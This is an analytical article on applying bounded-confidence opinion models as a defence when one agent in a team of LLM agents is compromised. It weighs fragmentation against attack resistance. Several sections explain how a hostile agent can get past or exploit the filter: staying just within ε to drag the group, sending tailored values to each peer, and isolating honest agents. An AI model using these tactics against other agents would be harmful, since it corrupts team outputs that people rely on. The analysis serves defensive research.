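# Bounded-confidence filtering against a compromised member in teams of AI agents

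## The proposal and the models behind it

In the mathematical study of how opinions form in groups, bounded confidence is the rule that each member listens only to those whose opinions are close to its own. Researchers formulated it around 2000 to explain how people who talk to one another can stay divided. The rule might also be useful in teams of AI agents, which are programs that run on large language models and exchange messages while they work on a task. If an attacker takes control of one agent, restricting whom the others listen to could limit the damage.

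Suppose that five agents have to estimate the number of disks in a jar that holds 400. Each guesses alone, then spends several rounds reading the other four agents' guesses and revising its own. Agents A, B, C and D are honest, meaning they follow the procedure and try to get the number right, and they start with 300, 360, 420 and 560. An attacker has compromised agent E, perhaps by planting instructions in a document that E read, and E answers 900 in every round. The honest agents don't know which agent to distrust. If they give all five guesses equal weight, E pulls their estimates upward.

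The proposal is that each agent ignore any message too far from its own current view. A guess of 900 is far from all four honest guesses, so all four honest agents ignore it. The filter only requires subtracting one guess from another, so it works without a list of trusted agents, a referee, or knowledge of the true number. But it can fail in two ways. A hostile message gets through if it is close enough to some honest agent's view, and an honest agent is shut out if its view is far from the others, in which case the others lose whatever it knew. A tighter limit makes the first failure rarer and the second more common, so any evaluation of the proposal has to count both.

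### The update rules

Dividing the guesses by 1,000 puts every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the rules easier to compare. The honest agents then start at 0.30, 0.36, 0.42 and 0.56. The number of honest agents is n (here 4), the number of compromised agents is m (here 1), the opinion that the compromised agents state is R (0.90), and the true value is τ (0.40).

The older model has no filter at all. In DeGroot averaging, which takes its name from a 1974 paper by the statistician Morris DeGroot, agent i gives every agent j a fixed weight aᵢⱼ. The weights are zero or more and add up to 1, and the agent's next opinion is the weighted average of everyone's current ones:

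xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + aᵢ₃x₃(t) + …

Here xᵢ(t) is the opinion of agent i in round t. With equal weights, all four honest agents move to 0.508 after one round. E keeps repeating R. From then on, the gap between the honest opinion and R is multiplied by n/(n+m), here four fifths, each round, and after ten rounds the honest agents are at about 0.85. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) derive the general result in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*. If all the other agents remain open to their peers and have no lasting attachment to their first opinions, a single agent that never changes its opinion eventually brings every agent connected to it to that opinion, even if it is neither competent nor well regarded.

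The Hegselmann-Krause model keeps the averaging but lets the weights depend on distance. As Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, define it, each agent takes into account only the agents whose opinions differ from its own by at most a confidence bound ε. It gives all of them, itself included, equal weight, and gives everyone else none:

xᵢ(t+1) = the average of all xⱼ(t) with |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε

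All agents move at the same time, and each one rechecks whom it can hear in the next round. With ε = 0.15, A hears B and C and moves to 0.36. C hears A, B and D and moves to 0.41. D hears only C and moves to 0.49. Nobody hears E. After this round the four honest opinions lie within 0.13 of one another, so in the second round every honest agent averages the same four numbers and the team agrees on 0.405, or 405 disks.

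| Agent | Start | After one round of plain averaging | After one round of Hegselmann-Krause, ε = 0.15 | After one round of Hegselmann-Krause, ε = 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.508 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.508 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.508 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.56 | 0.508 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| E (compromised) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last column shows the second failure. D starts 0.14 away from its nearest peer, so with ε = 0.13 it ignores everyone and everyone ignores it. A, B and C settle on 0.36, while D stays at 0.56 permanently. This is fragmentation, in which honest agents end up in two or more groups that no longer influence each other. A designer who does not know the honest agents' guesses in advance cannot tell that ε = 0.15 avoids this split and ε = 0.13 does not. The first failure requires only that the attacker send a less extreme value. If ε stays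 at 0.15 and E reports 0.60, D counts E's message and moves to 0.53 instead of 0.49. Because C listens to D, E's influence can then spread to C as well.

Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, use the same threshold with a different pattern of contact. At each step two agents meet at random. If their opinions differ by less than ε, each moves toward the other by a fraction μ of the difference, where μ lies between 0 and 0.5:

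xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ · (xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)), and the same for agent j with i and j exchanged

If they differ by more, nothing happens. Under the pairwise rule, the order of meetings matters as well as the distance between opinions. Suppose A meets C first, with the same five starting opinions, ε = 0.15 and μ = 0.5. They differ by 0.12, so both move to 0.36, where B already stands. D, at 0.56, is now 0.20 away from all three, so one meeting has isolated it under the same bound that led to consensus earlier. If C had met D first, both would have moved to 0.49, within reach of B.

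*Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007), a survey of both models, describes another difference. When all agents share one ε, a pairwise meeting leaves the group's average opinion unchanged, because one agent moves up by exactly as much as the other moves down. Hegselmann-Krause averaging can shift the average, as in the example, where the honest average fell from 0.410 to 0.405. An attacker removes this safeguard from the pairwise rule. Whenever an honest agent meets a compromised one within range, only the honest agent moves, which shifts the honest group's average.

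### Models of human groups

None of these authors had attackers in mind. The mathematician Ulrich Krause formulated the rule in papers of 1997 and 2000, and the philosopher Rainer Hegselmann joined him in exploring it by computer simulation. They wanted to explain why real communities often fail to reach consensus, when models in the DeGroot tradition produce it under very mild conditions. Bounded confidence was one answer to a question they quote from R. P. Abelson, who asked in 1964 "what on earth one must assume" to get a community that splits into two. In their opening example, which resembles the jar of disks, the United Nations asks a group of experts to merge their different estimates of the world's population in 2020 into a single figure.

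Deffuant and his co-authors developed their version independently, in a project that the European Union funded to improve its environmental policies for farming. They explained the threshold by saying that people whose views are too far apart "do not even bother to discuss", because they may not understand each other, may have conflicting interests or may be under social pressure. In simulations of both models, opinions converge when the threshold is wide enough and stay in separate clusters when it is narrow.

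In the human models, ε describes how open people are, and fragmentation is the phenomenon to explain. When the same mathematics is used as a defence, the designer of the agent team chooses ε, and fragmentation is a drawback of that choice. The original models also assume that every member follows the rule, but a compromised agent may not follow it. Some other filtering rules drop a fixed number of the highest and lowest values regardless of their distance, and others grade each message for correctness.

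### How language-model agents exchange messages

The round-based procedure in the example is common for language models. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023) introduced a version called "debate" and found that it outperformed a single model on six reasoning and factual tasks. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, use a now-standard form. Three copies of one model first answer a question independently. In each later round, every agent receives the question, its own previous response and those of the other two, and answers again. Most of their runs have three such rounds. A team can then take a majority vote, or stop when everyone agrees.

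The jar of disks has a real counterpart in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026). In that study, three small models from different companies saw photographs of 14 jars, holding between 38 and 589 disks. Each model gave a private estimate, talked with the others in a chat room for up to ten rounds to try to reach a consensus, and then gave a new private estimate. The number a group agreed on was more accurate than the average of its members' first guesses, with the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale falling from 0.195 to 0.164. Models that saw only each other's numbers, without talking, also improved, but less. Groups made up of copies of a single model gained nothing from talking.

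These results show what the group loses in the second failure. Honest messages improve the answer, partly because they give reasons along with the number. A filter that deletes a message because its number is too far away deletes those reasons too. The gain also depended on having different models in the group, and different models are presumably more likely to start with answers that are far apart, so a distance rule is more likely to delete their messages.

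In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) draw an analogy between the exchange of beliefs in debate and both DeGroot averaging and bounded confidence. A round in which all agents read all peers and then revise together looks much like a Hegselmann-Krause round. But a language model revises by reading text and writing a new answer rather than by computing an average, and no formula fixes how far its answer moves. The software that delivers the messages can enforce ε by comparing each incoming number with the receiver's last answer and withholding those that differ by more than ε, but it cannot control how the receiver uses the messages that remain.

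The comparison also needs a measure of distance between answers. Numerical estimates have one, but multiple-choice answers have no natural order. Deffuant and colleagues tried one solution in a model of human opinions, where each agent held a list of yes-or-no views and two agents influenced each other only if they disagreed on few enough items. Clusters formed in this model too.

### Kinds of compromised agent

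The simplest compromised agent holds a fixed false position, as E does. Abedini and colleagues describe how an attacker could create one in a team of language models by prompting an agent to insist on a wrong answer with authority and persistence. The attacker cannot rewrite the honest agents' instructions or see their private starting beliefs, and it has to keep to the format and order of the rounds. It can influence the honest agents only through the content of its messages, but under plain averaging that is enough to pull them toward the false position.

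An agent that adapts is harder to stop, since it can read the honest opinions before choosing its next message. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, let hostile agents do this in a game where a team has to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. In every round each agent proposes a number with a written justification, reads the other proposals and votes on whether to stop. The hostile agents see the history, keep private notes on strategy and write justifications meant to sound cooperative. They aim to prevent agreement, and any lasting disagreement counts as success. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, pursue the same aim by telling some hostile agents to push high and others to push low so that the honest ones split. Preventing agreement is an important aim to consider with a distance filter, because the filter can split the honest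 agents by itself.

In the game that Berdoz and colleagues set up, every message goes to everyone, so neither kind can tell different peers different things. An agent that can is more dangerous. The technical literature often calls any agent that can send arbitrary messages "Byzantine", but *Consensus of Multi-Agent Networks in the Presence of Adversaries* (2012) reserves the word for agents that can send different information to different neighbours, and calls those that cannot "malicious". The distinction matters for a distance filter. With ε = 0.15, if E must send everyone the same value, it can influence D with 0.60, but C, at 0.42, is too far away and ignores it. If E can send separate messages, it can send 0.45 to A, 0.51 to B, 0.57 to C and 0.71 to D. Each message is just within its recipient's bound, so all four move up.

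### Agreement and correctness

A team can agree on a wrong answer, so a defence that protects agreement does not necessarily protect the result. Both number games above measure only agreement. The agents have no stake in which number wins, and a run succeeds when all honest agents hold the same one. Berdoz and colleagues also require that an honest agent proposed that number at the start. Even with no hostile agent, only 41.6% of their 600 runs ended in such an agreement.

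Where questions have right answers, agents often agree on a wrong one. Wang and colleagues ran four-round debates among three different models on multiple-choice questions. When the models disagreed at first, all three ended up agreeing on a wrong answer in 23.9% of cases. Batra and colleagues found that debate raised the share of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with a control in which the agents reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's responses. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), describing the agents' relations to one another in more positive terms raised the share of initially disputed questions that ended in wrong consensus from 11.2% to 32.0%. None of these experiments included an attacker.

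In the jar example, plain averaging would rank first if agreement were the only test, because the honest agents agree perfectly after one round and keep agreeing while E leads them away from the true value. Plain averaging ranks last on correctness. Measuring correctness also reveals the error caused by a bound that is too tight, since A, B and C settle on 360 disks although the four honest guesses averaged 410 and the jar holds 400.

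Neither of the two original rules contains the true value τ, so nothing in them draws a group toward it. A filter built on them can keep a hostile agent from shifting honest estimates, but those estimates must already be good. If τ is 0.40, four honest agents start near 0.60, and a fifth honest agent starts at 0.40, a bound of 0.15 makes the four ignore the correct estimate.

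## When the rule splits a group that has no attacker

The honest agents in the jar example split at ε = 0.13, and under the original rules separated groups cannot rejoin. A designer choosing ε therefore needs to know how often a given bound causes a split. Most published figures come from large groups whose starting opinions are spread evenly over the whole scale, and they are a poor guide for teams of three or five agents.

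### Why a split is permanent

Suppose the opinions are in order along the scale and a gap wider than ε separates two neighbours. Every agent below the gap hears only others below the gap, so its next opinion cannot be higher than the highest opinion there. In the same way, no agent above the gap can move below the lowest opinion on that side. The gap therefore cannot narrow. *On the Convergence of the Hegselmann-Krause System* (Bhattacharyya, Braverman and colleagues, 2012) states formally that the two sides evolve as independent systems from that moment on. The argument also covers the Deffuant model, because two agents that meet both end up between their earlier opinions.

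The argument holds only if opinions lie on a line. If each answer is a pair of numbers, a separated agent can come back into range. Bhattacharyya and colleagues give an example with ε = 1 and agents at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (½, 1). The third agent starts about 1.12 away from each of the others. After one round, those two have met at (½, 0), exactly 1 away from the third, so all three then merge. However, Lorenz reports that adding independent issues raises the bound a group needs for consensus, so extra dimensions do not make agreement easier in general.

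A group can also split when no gap exists at the start, as Hegselmann and Krause describe. Agents at the two ends have peers on one side only, so they move inward immediately, and opinions bunch up near the ends. Agents from the thinner middle then move toward these bunches until a gap opens between them. In their run with evenly spaced opinions and ε = 0.2, the group split in the sixth round.

Hegarty and Wedin (2014), in *The Hegselmann-Krause dynamics for equally spaced agents*, proved what happens when neighbours start exactly ε apart. Take six agents at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, with ε = 0.2. In the first round only the two end agents move, to 0.1 and 0.9. After four rounds the group has contracted so that the two middle agents are 0.16 apart and each end agent is within range of the middle agent on its side. In the fifth round each middle agent therefore averages in two peers from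 its own side and only one from the other. This moves the middle agents 0.24 apart, and the six end as two camps of three, near 0.33 and 0.67. Five agents spaced the same way all reach agreement. In larger groups, three agents break off at each end after every five rounds, until fewer than six remain in the middle.

### Thresholds for large groups

Simulations usually draw each starting opinion uniformly at random from 0 to 1. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, when every agent can hear every other, these simulations reach consensus once the confidence bound ε exceeds a threshold of about 0.2. Hegselmann and Krause ran 625 agents from a single random start and found 38 surviving opinions at ε = 0.01, two camps at 0.15 and consensus at 0.25. Fortunato, in *On the Consensus Threshold for the Opinion Dynamics of Krause-Hegselmann*, ran groups of 5,000 and 10,000 agents 1,000 times at each setting,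 updating the agents one after another, and placed the threshold between 0.195 and 0.202. Hegarty, Wedin and colleagues (2015), in *Recent progress on the Hegselmann-Krause bounded confidence model*, report a threshold just under 0.2 in simulations with up to 100,000 agents, but note that it had not yet been proved for uniformly random starts.

Other figures for the same model range from 0.19 to 0.25, and much of the variation comes from group size and method. In *Nonmonotonic consensus transitions in bounded-confidence dynamics on unbiased networks*, Molignini (2025) found the change near 0.25 for 50 well-connected agents, moving toward 0.2 as the group grew. With 50 agents, the change was gradual, spread over a range of ε about 0.07 wide. Lorenz modelled a continuous distribution of opinions instead of individual agents and got 0.19, while an earlier calculation of that type gave 0.22.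 He suggests that the results may differ because the calculations treated time differently, or because one divided the scale into 1,001 intervals and the other into 1,000. An odd number leaves one interval in the centre, which makes consensus easier.

The threshold also depends on who can hear whom. Fortunato found that it rises to 0.5 on sparse networks, such as a grid on which each agent has four neighbours. He conjectured that in very large groups the threshold is about 0.2 if the average number of neighbours grows without limit as the group grows, and 0.5 otherwise. In Molignini's sparse networks of 50 to 500 agents, a few agents stayed outside the main group even at high ε. Near ε = 0.2, adding links to a sparse network first helped consensus and then undid it.

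The literature gives two thresholds for ε in the Deffuant model: about 0.27 for keeping one large central cluster, and 0.5 for bringing every agent into it. Lorenz's calculation for a very large population shows the central cluster splitting in two when ε falls to about 0.27. Between 0.27 and 0.5, the central cluster dominates, but small groups survive at the extremes. Fortunato confirmed the higher threshold on four kinds of network in *Universality of the Threshold for Complete Consensus for the Opinion Dynamics*. In runs with 10,000 agents who could all meet, almost none ended in complete agreement up to ε = 0.46, and all did above 0.5. Just below 0.5, the dissenters may be a few agents or even one.

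Fortunato also gives an informal argument for the value 0.5. Agents near 0 can interact with opinions up to ε, so the lowest cluster forms around ε/2, and by symmetry the highest forms around 1 − ε/2. These clusters are 1 − ε apart, so they are within ε of each other only if ε is above 0.5. In that case they merge at the centre of the scale. No remaining agent is more than 0.5 from the centre, so the merged cluster eventually absorbs everyone.

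Proofs exist for some special cases. *Further results on consensus formation in the Deffuant model* (Häggström and Hirscher, 2013) describes a theorem by Nicolas Lanchier about an infinite line of agents who each talk only to their two neighbours. If their starting values are uniformly distributed, all of them converge on 0.5 when ε is above 0.5, and they split into infinitely many local groups when it is below. For finite groups, *Consensus in the Hegselmann-Krause model* (Lanchier and Li, 2021) proves that the chance of consensus is at least (4ε − 3)/(4ε − 2) on any connected network when ε is above 0.75. The same bound holds for the Deffuant model. The bound is weak, guaranteeing only a 37.5% chance of consensus at ε = 0.9 and 50% at ε = 1, where no agent ignores any other.

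| Model and setting (uniform starts) | What happens above the threshold | Threshold ε | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegselmann-Krause, thousands of agents, all connected | All agents agree | About 0.2 | Simulation (Fortunato) |
| Hegselmann-Krause, 50 agents, well connected | Nearly all agents agree | About 0.25 | Simulation (Molignini) |
| Hegselmann-Krause, large sparse networks | All agents agree | 0.5 | Simulation and conjecture (Fortunato) |
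| Deffuant, very large group, all connected | One cluster dominates | About 0.27 | Numerical calculation (Lorenz) |
| Deffuant, four kinds of network | All agents agree | 0.5 | Simulation (Fortunato) |
| Deffuant, infinite line | All agents agree | 0.5 | Proof (Lanchier) |

Below these thresholds, the number of large Deffuant clusters is roughly the whole-number part of 1/(2ε). This formula gives two clusters at ε = 0.2 and five at ε = 0.1. It excludes the small groups at the extremes and between the large clusters.

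All of these figures assume that every agent uses the same ε. Lorenz reports that a Deffuant population can reach consensus with a mixture of two bounds, each too narrow on its own, such as 0.11 and 0.22. But the agents with the wider bound tend to drift toward clusters of agents with the narrower one. The final opinion may therefore be far from the original average, which makes mixed bounds a poor choice for a team that needs an accurate number.

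### Wider bounds can undo agreement

Narrowing ε is harder to manage because it does not always make agreement less likely. In Lorenz's calculations for the Hegselmann-Krause model, consensus gives way to two camps as ε falls, then returns at still lower values. Reaching consensus at those lower values is extremely slow, and his longest run took 21,431 steps.

A small group in the middle can reunite two camps. Suppose ten agents are at 0.35, ten are at 0.65 and one is at 0.50, with ε = 0.16. The camps cannot hear each other, but both hear the middle agent and move one eleventh of the way toward it each round. After seven rounds, they are close enough to merge. With 1,000 agents in each camp, this takes about 630 rounds.

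*Bounded Confidence Revisited* (Hegselmann, 2023) corrects Hegselmann and Krause's original suggestion that the model's transitions are smooth as the confidence bound ε increases. The transitions are "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic", and a consensus reached at one bound can break down at a larger one.

Five agents are enough to produce this effect. Suppose that they guess 100, 150, 310, 500 and 690 disks, or 0.10, 0.15, 0.31, 0.50 and 0.69 on the usual scale. Applying the Hegselmann-Krause rule by hand gives these outcomes:

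| ε | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | Three groups, at 181, 500 and 690 disks |
| 0.20 | Everyone agrees on 342 |
| 0.22 | Two groups, at 213 and 548 |
| 0.24 | Everyone agrees on 336 |

The agent at 310 links the low guesses to the high ones. With ε = 0.20, it hears 150 and 500 and moves to 320, which keeps it in contact with both sides. With ε = 0.22, it also hears 100 and moves to 265 instead. The agent at 500 doesn't move, and the 235 disks between them exceed the bound, so the team splits. With ε = 0.24, the first round is the same, but 235 is within the bound, so the two agents stay in contact. A designer who widened the bound from 0.20 to 0.22 to preserve more honest communication would therefore cut the two groups off from each other.

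The outcome can change only when ε passes a distance that occurs between two agents at some point in the process. In this example, every bound from 0.21 up to just under 0.35 selects the same peers for each agent in the first round. Hegselmann describes an algorithm that finds all the critical values of ε for any given start, and he reports that there are finitely many in every case he analysed. The algorithm requires exact fractions, because even a tiny rounding error can put a distance on the wrong side of the bound.

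Rounding error can change how the six evenly spaced agents split. Computers usually store decimals as binary approximations, and in standard double-precision arithmetic 0.8 − 0.6 is 0.20000000000000007. A program that compares this result with the limit of 0.2 cuts the agents at 0.8 and 1 off from the other four in the first round. With exact arithmetic, the group stays connected until the fifth round, then splits into two groups of three. A message filter can avoid this particular error by comparing whole numbers of disks.

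### Random departures from the rule

The split that a strict threshold produces can also disappear if agents occasionally hear someone they would normally ignore. Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz (2016), in *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, simulated 1,000 agents under the Hegselmann-Krause rule. With strict bounds, the group split for ε below 0.23. They then gave each agent a 0.001 chance per round of hearing any given peer outside its bound. The clusters gradually merged, and the group reached consensus even with very narrow bounds.

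The next simulations used a different kind of noise. After each update, an agent had a 10% chance of replacing its opinion with a random one. Clusters became stable again, even with occasional contact between them. Each cluster lost members to these replacements, but agents with new random opinions soon joined one cluster or another, so losses and gains balanced. In a version with a more gradual cutoff and a 50% replacement rate, social influence was too weak to maintain clusters.

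Deliberately letting distant messages through with a small probability would do far too little to remedy fragmentation in a three-round debate among five agents. In a group of 1,000, a probability of 0.001 per peer lets an agent hear up to about one distant peer per round on average. Five agents have only 20 sender-receiver pairs, so the same probability lets through at most one distant message in the whole team every 50 rounds on average. A much higher probability would be necessary, and it would admit hostile messages as well.

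### How long the process takes

Under the Hegselmann-Krause rule with a common ε, opinions always stop changing after a finite number of rounds. Bhattacharyya and colleagues proved that, for n agents on a line, this number grows no faster than n³. In *A quadratic lower bound for the convergence rate*, Wedin and Hegarty (2014) constructed starting positions for which it grows as n², so the worst case lies between the two. Under the Deffuant rule, opinions usually approach their final values without reaching them in finite time. Molignini found that groups take longer to settle near the transition from fragmentation to consensus.

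These results describe growth in large groups, but even five agents may need more rounds than a typical debate provides. In the example with five guesses and ε = 0.20, the agents agree in the fifth round. After three rounds their answers are still 235, 235, 294, 434 and 510, so a team stopped there would look divided even though it was two rounds from agreement. The six evenly spaced agents have not yet split after three rounds, but they soon would if the debate continued.

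### Small teams

When a large group's starting opinions are drawn uniformly, they fill the scale so densely that neighboring opinions are hardly ever more than 0.2 apart. Gaps that wide are much more likely with only five opinions. An exact formula gives the chance that five opinions start with no gap wider than ε.

If n opinions are drawn uniformly from a scale of length 1, the chance that one particular gap between neighboring opinions, such as the gap between the lowest two, is wider than ε is (1 − ε)ⁿ. When the gap is that wide, removing a stretch of length ε from it and sliding all the higher opinions down leaves n opinions on a scale of length 1 − ε. Every arrangement on the shorter scale comes from exactly one original, so the chance that the gap is wider than ε equals the chance that n random opinions all fall within a given stretch of length 1 − ε. By the same reasoning, the chance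 that k particular gaps are all wider than ε is (1 − kε)ⁿ, as long as kε is below 1.

There are n − 1 gaps between neighbours. Subtracting (1 − ε)ⁿ once for each of them counts arrangements with two wide gaps twice, so those have to be added back, and so on in alternation:

P(no gap above ε) = Σₖ (−1)ᵏ · C(n−1, k) · (1 − kε)ⁿ

The sum starts at k = 0 and includes only terms with kε below 1. C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n − 1 gaps. For five agents and ε = 0.2, the terms are 1 − 1.3107 + 0.4666 − 0.0410 + 0.0003, which gives 0.115. The percentages below are calculated from this formula and do not come from the literature.

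| Agents | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19.2% | 37.8% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 13.4% | 35.6% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 11.5% | 38.9% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 24.3% | 75.0% | 99.1% |
| 15 | 55.0% | 93.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At ε = 0.2, roughly the threshold for consensus among thousands of agents, nearly nine in ten teams of five start with a gap wider than ε between neighboring opinions, and so split permanently. Teams of three, the most common size in language-model debates, split almost as often.

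In both models, a group can reach consensus only if it starts without a wide gap, because such a gap never closes. In the Hegselmann-Krause model, starting without one also guarantees consensus for up to four agents, as Hegselmann and Krause report, so the first two rows give the exact chance of consensus. With five or more agents, the percentages are only upper limits. For example, the five guesses that split at ε = 0.22 had no starting gap above 0.19. With 50 agents, almost every group starts without a wide gap at ε = 0.2, yet Molignini's simulations show fragmentation at that bound.

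Widening the bound could prevent the split. For a 95% chance that no gap between neighboring first answers exceeds the bound, five agents need ε of about 0.58 and three need about 0.71. But with any bound of 0.5 or more, an agent in the middle of the scale takes every possible opinion into account, including the most extreme hostile one. For small teams with widely scattered first answers, a bound that reliably keeps the honest agents together therefore filters out very little.

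Real teams may do better or worse than the table suggests, because there is little reason to expect their first answers to be uniform. If five honest answers are spread evenly over a stretch 0.4 wide, a bound of 0.2 covers half of it, so the relevant table entry is 87.5% instead of 11.5%. The outcome depends on the size of ε relative to the spread of honest answers, so the designer has to estimate that spread for each kind of task.

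Answers can also form clumps, for instance if some agents read a question one way and the rest read it another way. Häggström and Hirscher showed that, for Deffuant agents on an infinite line, the threshold is the largest of three distances: from the average starting opinion to the lowest possible one, from the average to the highest possible one, and across any gap in the possible starting opinions that contains the average. If each agent is equally likely to start between 0 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the gap is 0.6 wide, so the threshold is 0.6 instead of 0.5. Adding more agents with the same two readings does not lower the threshold, since none of them starts in the gap.

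## What one hostile agent can do under the rule

If the honest agents' first answers are close enough together, they agree even under a narrow bound. The bound, ε, then determines how far one hostile message can move their shared opinion. Suppose n = 4 honest agents all hold the opinion x, and one compromised agent, E (m = 1), keeps sending messages. Figures below without a named author come from applying the update rule by hand.

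### Where the hostile message stands

Suppose the honest agents agree on 0.3, ε is 0.2, and E always sends 1. E's message is 0.7 away from their opinion, which is more than ε, so every honest agent ignores it in every round and E has no effect. Under plain averaging, the gap between their opinion and E's would again shrink by a factor of 0.8 each round, and the team would move from 0.3 to about 0.92 in ten rounds.

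A smaller lie gets past the filter. If E keeps reporting 0.5, the honest agents include the message in their average, and the gap shrinks by the same factor of 0.8 each round. Because the gap only shrinks, the message never goes out of range. The honest agents cover half the distance to 0.5 in just over three rounds and get arbitrarily close to it if the exchange continues. For messages inside the bound, the rule is the same as plain averaging.

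E can move the team further by raising its message each round. If it always states x + ε, which is 0.2 above the honest agents' current opinion, they move up by mε/(n + m) each round. Here that is 0.04 a round, or 0.4 over ten rounds. The drift slows only when x comes within ε of 1, the highest value E can state. The filter limits how far E can move the team in one round but not in total. A trimming filter would stop this drift by dropping E's message as the highest one.

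| Rule and hostile message | Honest opinion after 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, E insists on 1 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| ε = 0.2, E insists on 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| ε = 0.2, E insists on 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| ε = 0.2, E always states x + 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

In the jar example, E's guess of 900 disks was harmless, and the honest agents agreed on 405 with ε = 0.15. If E now reports 555, they move to 435. If it then reports 585, they move to 465. If E continues this way, their guess rises by 30 each round and reaches 705 after ten rounds in total, although the jar holds 400 disks. To do this, E needs to know ε and the others' current guesses. The procedure shows it the guesses, and it can find ε by trial, because a report that is too far away wastes only one round.

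### Published results on steering a group

*Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) proves that this works from almost any start. The model has n honest agents that follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule and one "strategic" agent that may state any opinion in each round. If all starting opinions and the target lie between ε and 1 − ε, the strategic agent can bring everyone to the target within (2n + 1)/ε + 2 rounds. It first states an opinion ε above the lowest honest one, which pulls up the bottom of the group until all honest agents are within range of one another and can merge. It then leads the merged group to the target at ε/(n + 1) per round, the same speed as in the calculation above.

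With four honest agents and ε = 0.2, the strategic agent can always reach its target within 47 rounds. Halving ε roughly doubles that time, but the agent can still reach the target for any ε above zero. Under plain averaging, the corresponding theorem shows that 14 rounds are enough to bring every honest agent within 0.05 of any target, if each gives the strategic agent a weight of one fifth.

A deadline gives the honest agents some protection while their opinions are still scattered. Hegselmann and colleagues study 11 agents that start at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, with ε = 0.15. A strategic agent tries to bring as many of them as possible between 0.375 and 0.625, where three of them start. It can have at most five there after three rounds and six after six rounds, but all 11 after ten. Good attacks were very hard to find. The best result for seven, eight or nine rounds remained unknown after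 long computation, and one attack that appeared to win ten agents won only four when the researchers recalculated it without rounding errors. Once the honest agents agree, an attacker no longer needs such planning and can move them by staying ε ahead.

Glendinning, Gomes and Wolfram (2025), in *What is the optimal way to lie?*, reach a similar conclusion for a liar who can tell each listener something different. In their continuous-time version of the model, the liar pays a penalty for stating opinions that differ from the one it wants the group to adopt. When the penalty is small, its best strategy is to stay close to the edge of each listener's confidence interval. They prove that, for any bound, a small enough penalty guarantees that everyone ends at the liar's goal. With a larger penalty, distant agents may be out of the liar's direct reach, but honest agents in between can draw them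 into range. In a simulation that also favoured lying to few agents, the liar concentrated on those in contact with the most extreme members of the group.

E's movements are evidence of this strategy, because an honest agent at E's position would move toward the group, while E keeps moving away. When Glendinning and colleagues penalised the liar strongly enough for changing its opinion in a way that an honest agent would not, the liar failed to bring the group to its goal. Their simulation had no confidence bound, so it does not show that such a check would work with a distance filter.

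### Fixed agents and random error

Chazelle and Wang (2015) prove in *Inertial Hegselmann-Krause Systems* that if hostile agents never change their opinions, the honest agents' opinions always converge, however many hostile agents there are. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes. The proof also shows that an honest agent that stays in contact with a fixed agent, directly or through a chain of peers, ends at a weighted average of the fixed agents' opinions. The weights depend only on who is in range of whom. If there is only one fixed opinion, every honest agent that stays connected to it converges to it, and the honest agents' starting opinions matter only because they determine who is connected.

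A fixed message outside the bound has no effect if the honest agents follow the rule exactly, but it can influence them if their updates contain small random errors. Su, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Fragmentation Modeling of Hegselmann-Krause-Type Dynamics*, add such an error to every update. They prove that if the largest possible error is below ε/(2(n + 1)), a fixed agent draws in the whole group from any distance with probability 1. The honest agents end up no farther from the fixed agent than n + 1 times the largest possible error.

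The proof relies on a long run of errors that all happen to point toward the fixed agent, so capture may take an extremely long time. In the jar example, the theorem covers errors of up to just under 15 disks. The team at 405 would have to drift 345 disks before a message of 900 came into range, which takes more than 23 rounds even if every error points upward. Language models' answers vary at random, but the risk of capture matters more for agents that exchange messages indefinitely than for a three-round debate.

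### Keeping honest agents apart

An attacker who wants to prevent agreement can use the filter to split the honest agents. In the jar example, ε = 0.15 avoided a split when E insisted on 900. If E instead reports 710 in the first round, only D, at 560, is close enough to take it into account. D averages 420, 560 and 710 and moves to 563, while C moves to 410 as before. The gap between them is now 153 disks, which exceeds the bound, so D is cut off from A, B and C. E needed only one message to cause the split that the designer chose ε to avoid.

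E can also exploit D's isolation. D now averages only its own opinion and E's message, so E can move it by ε/2, or 75 disks, a round. When all four honest agents were in range of one another, E could move each of them by only 30. So besides cutting off communication, fragmentation increases the hostile agent's influence over whoever is isolated. Glendinning and colleagues use a version of the rule that avoids this increase. It always divides by the size of the whole group, which has the same effect as replacing each ignored message with the receiver's own opinion. E could then move D by only 30 disks a round.

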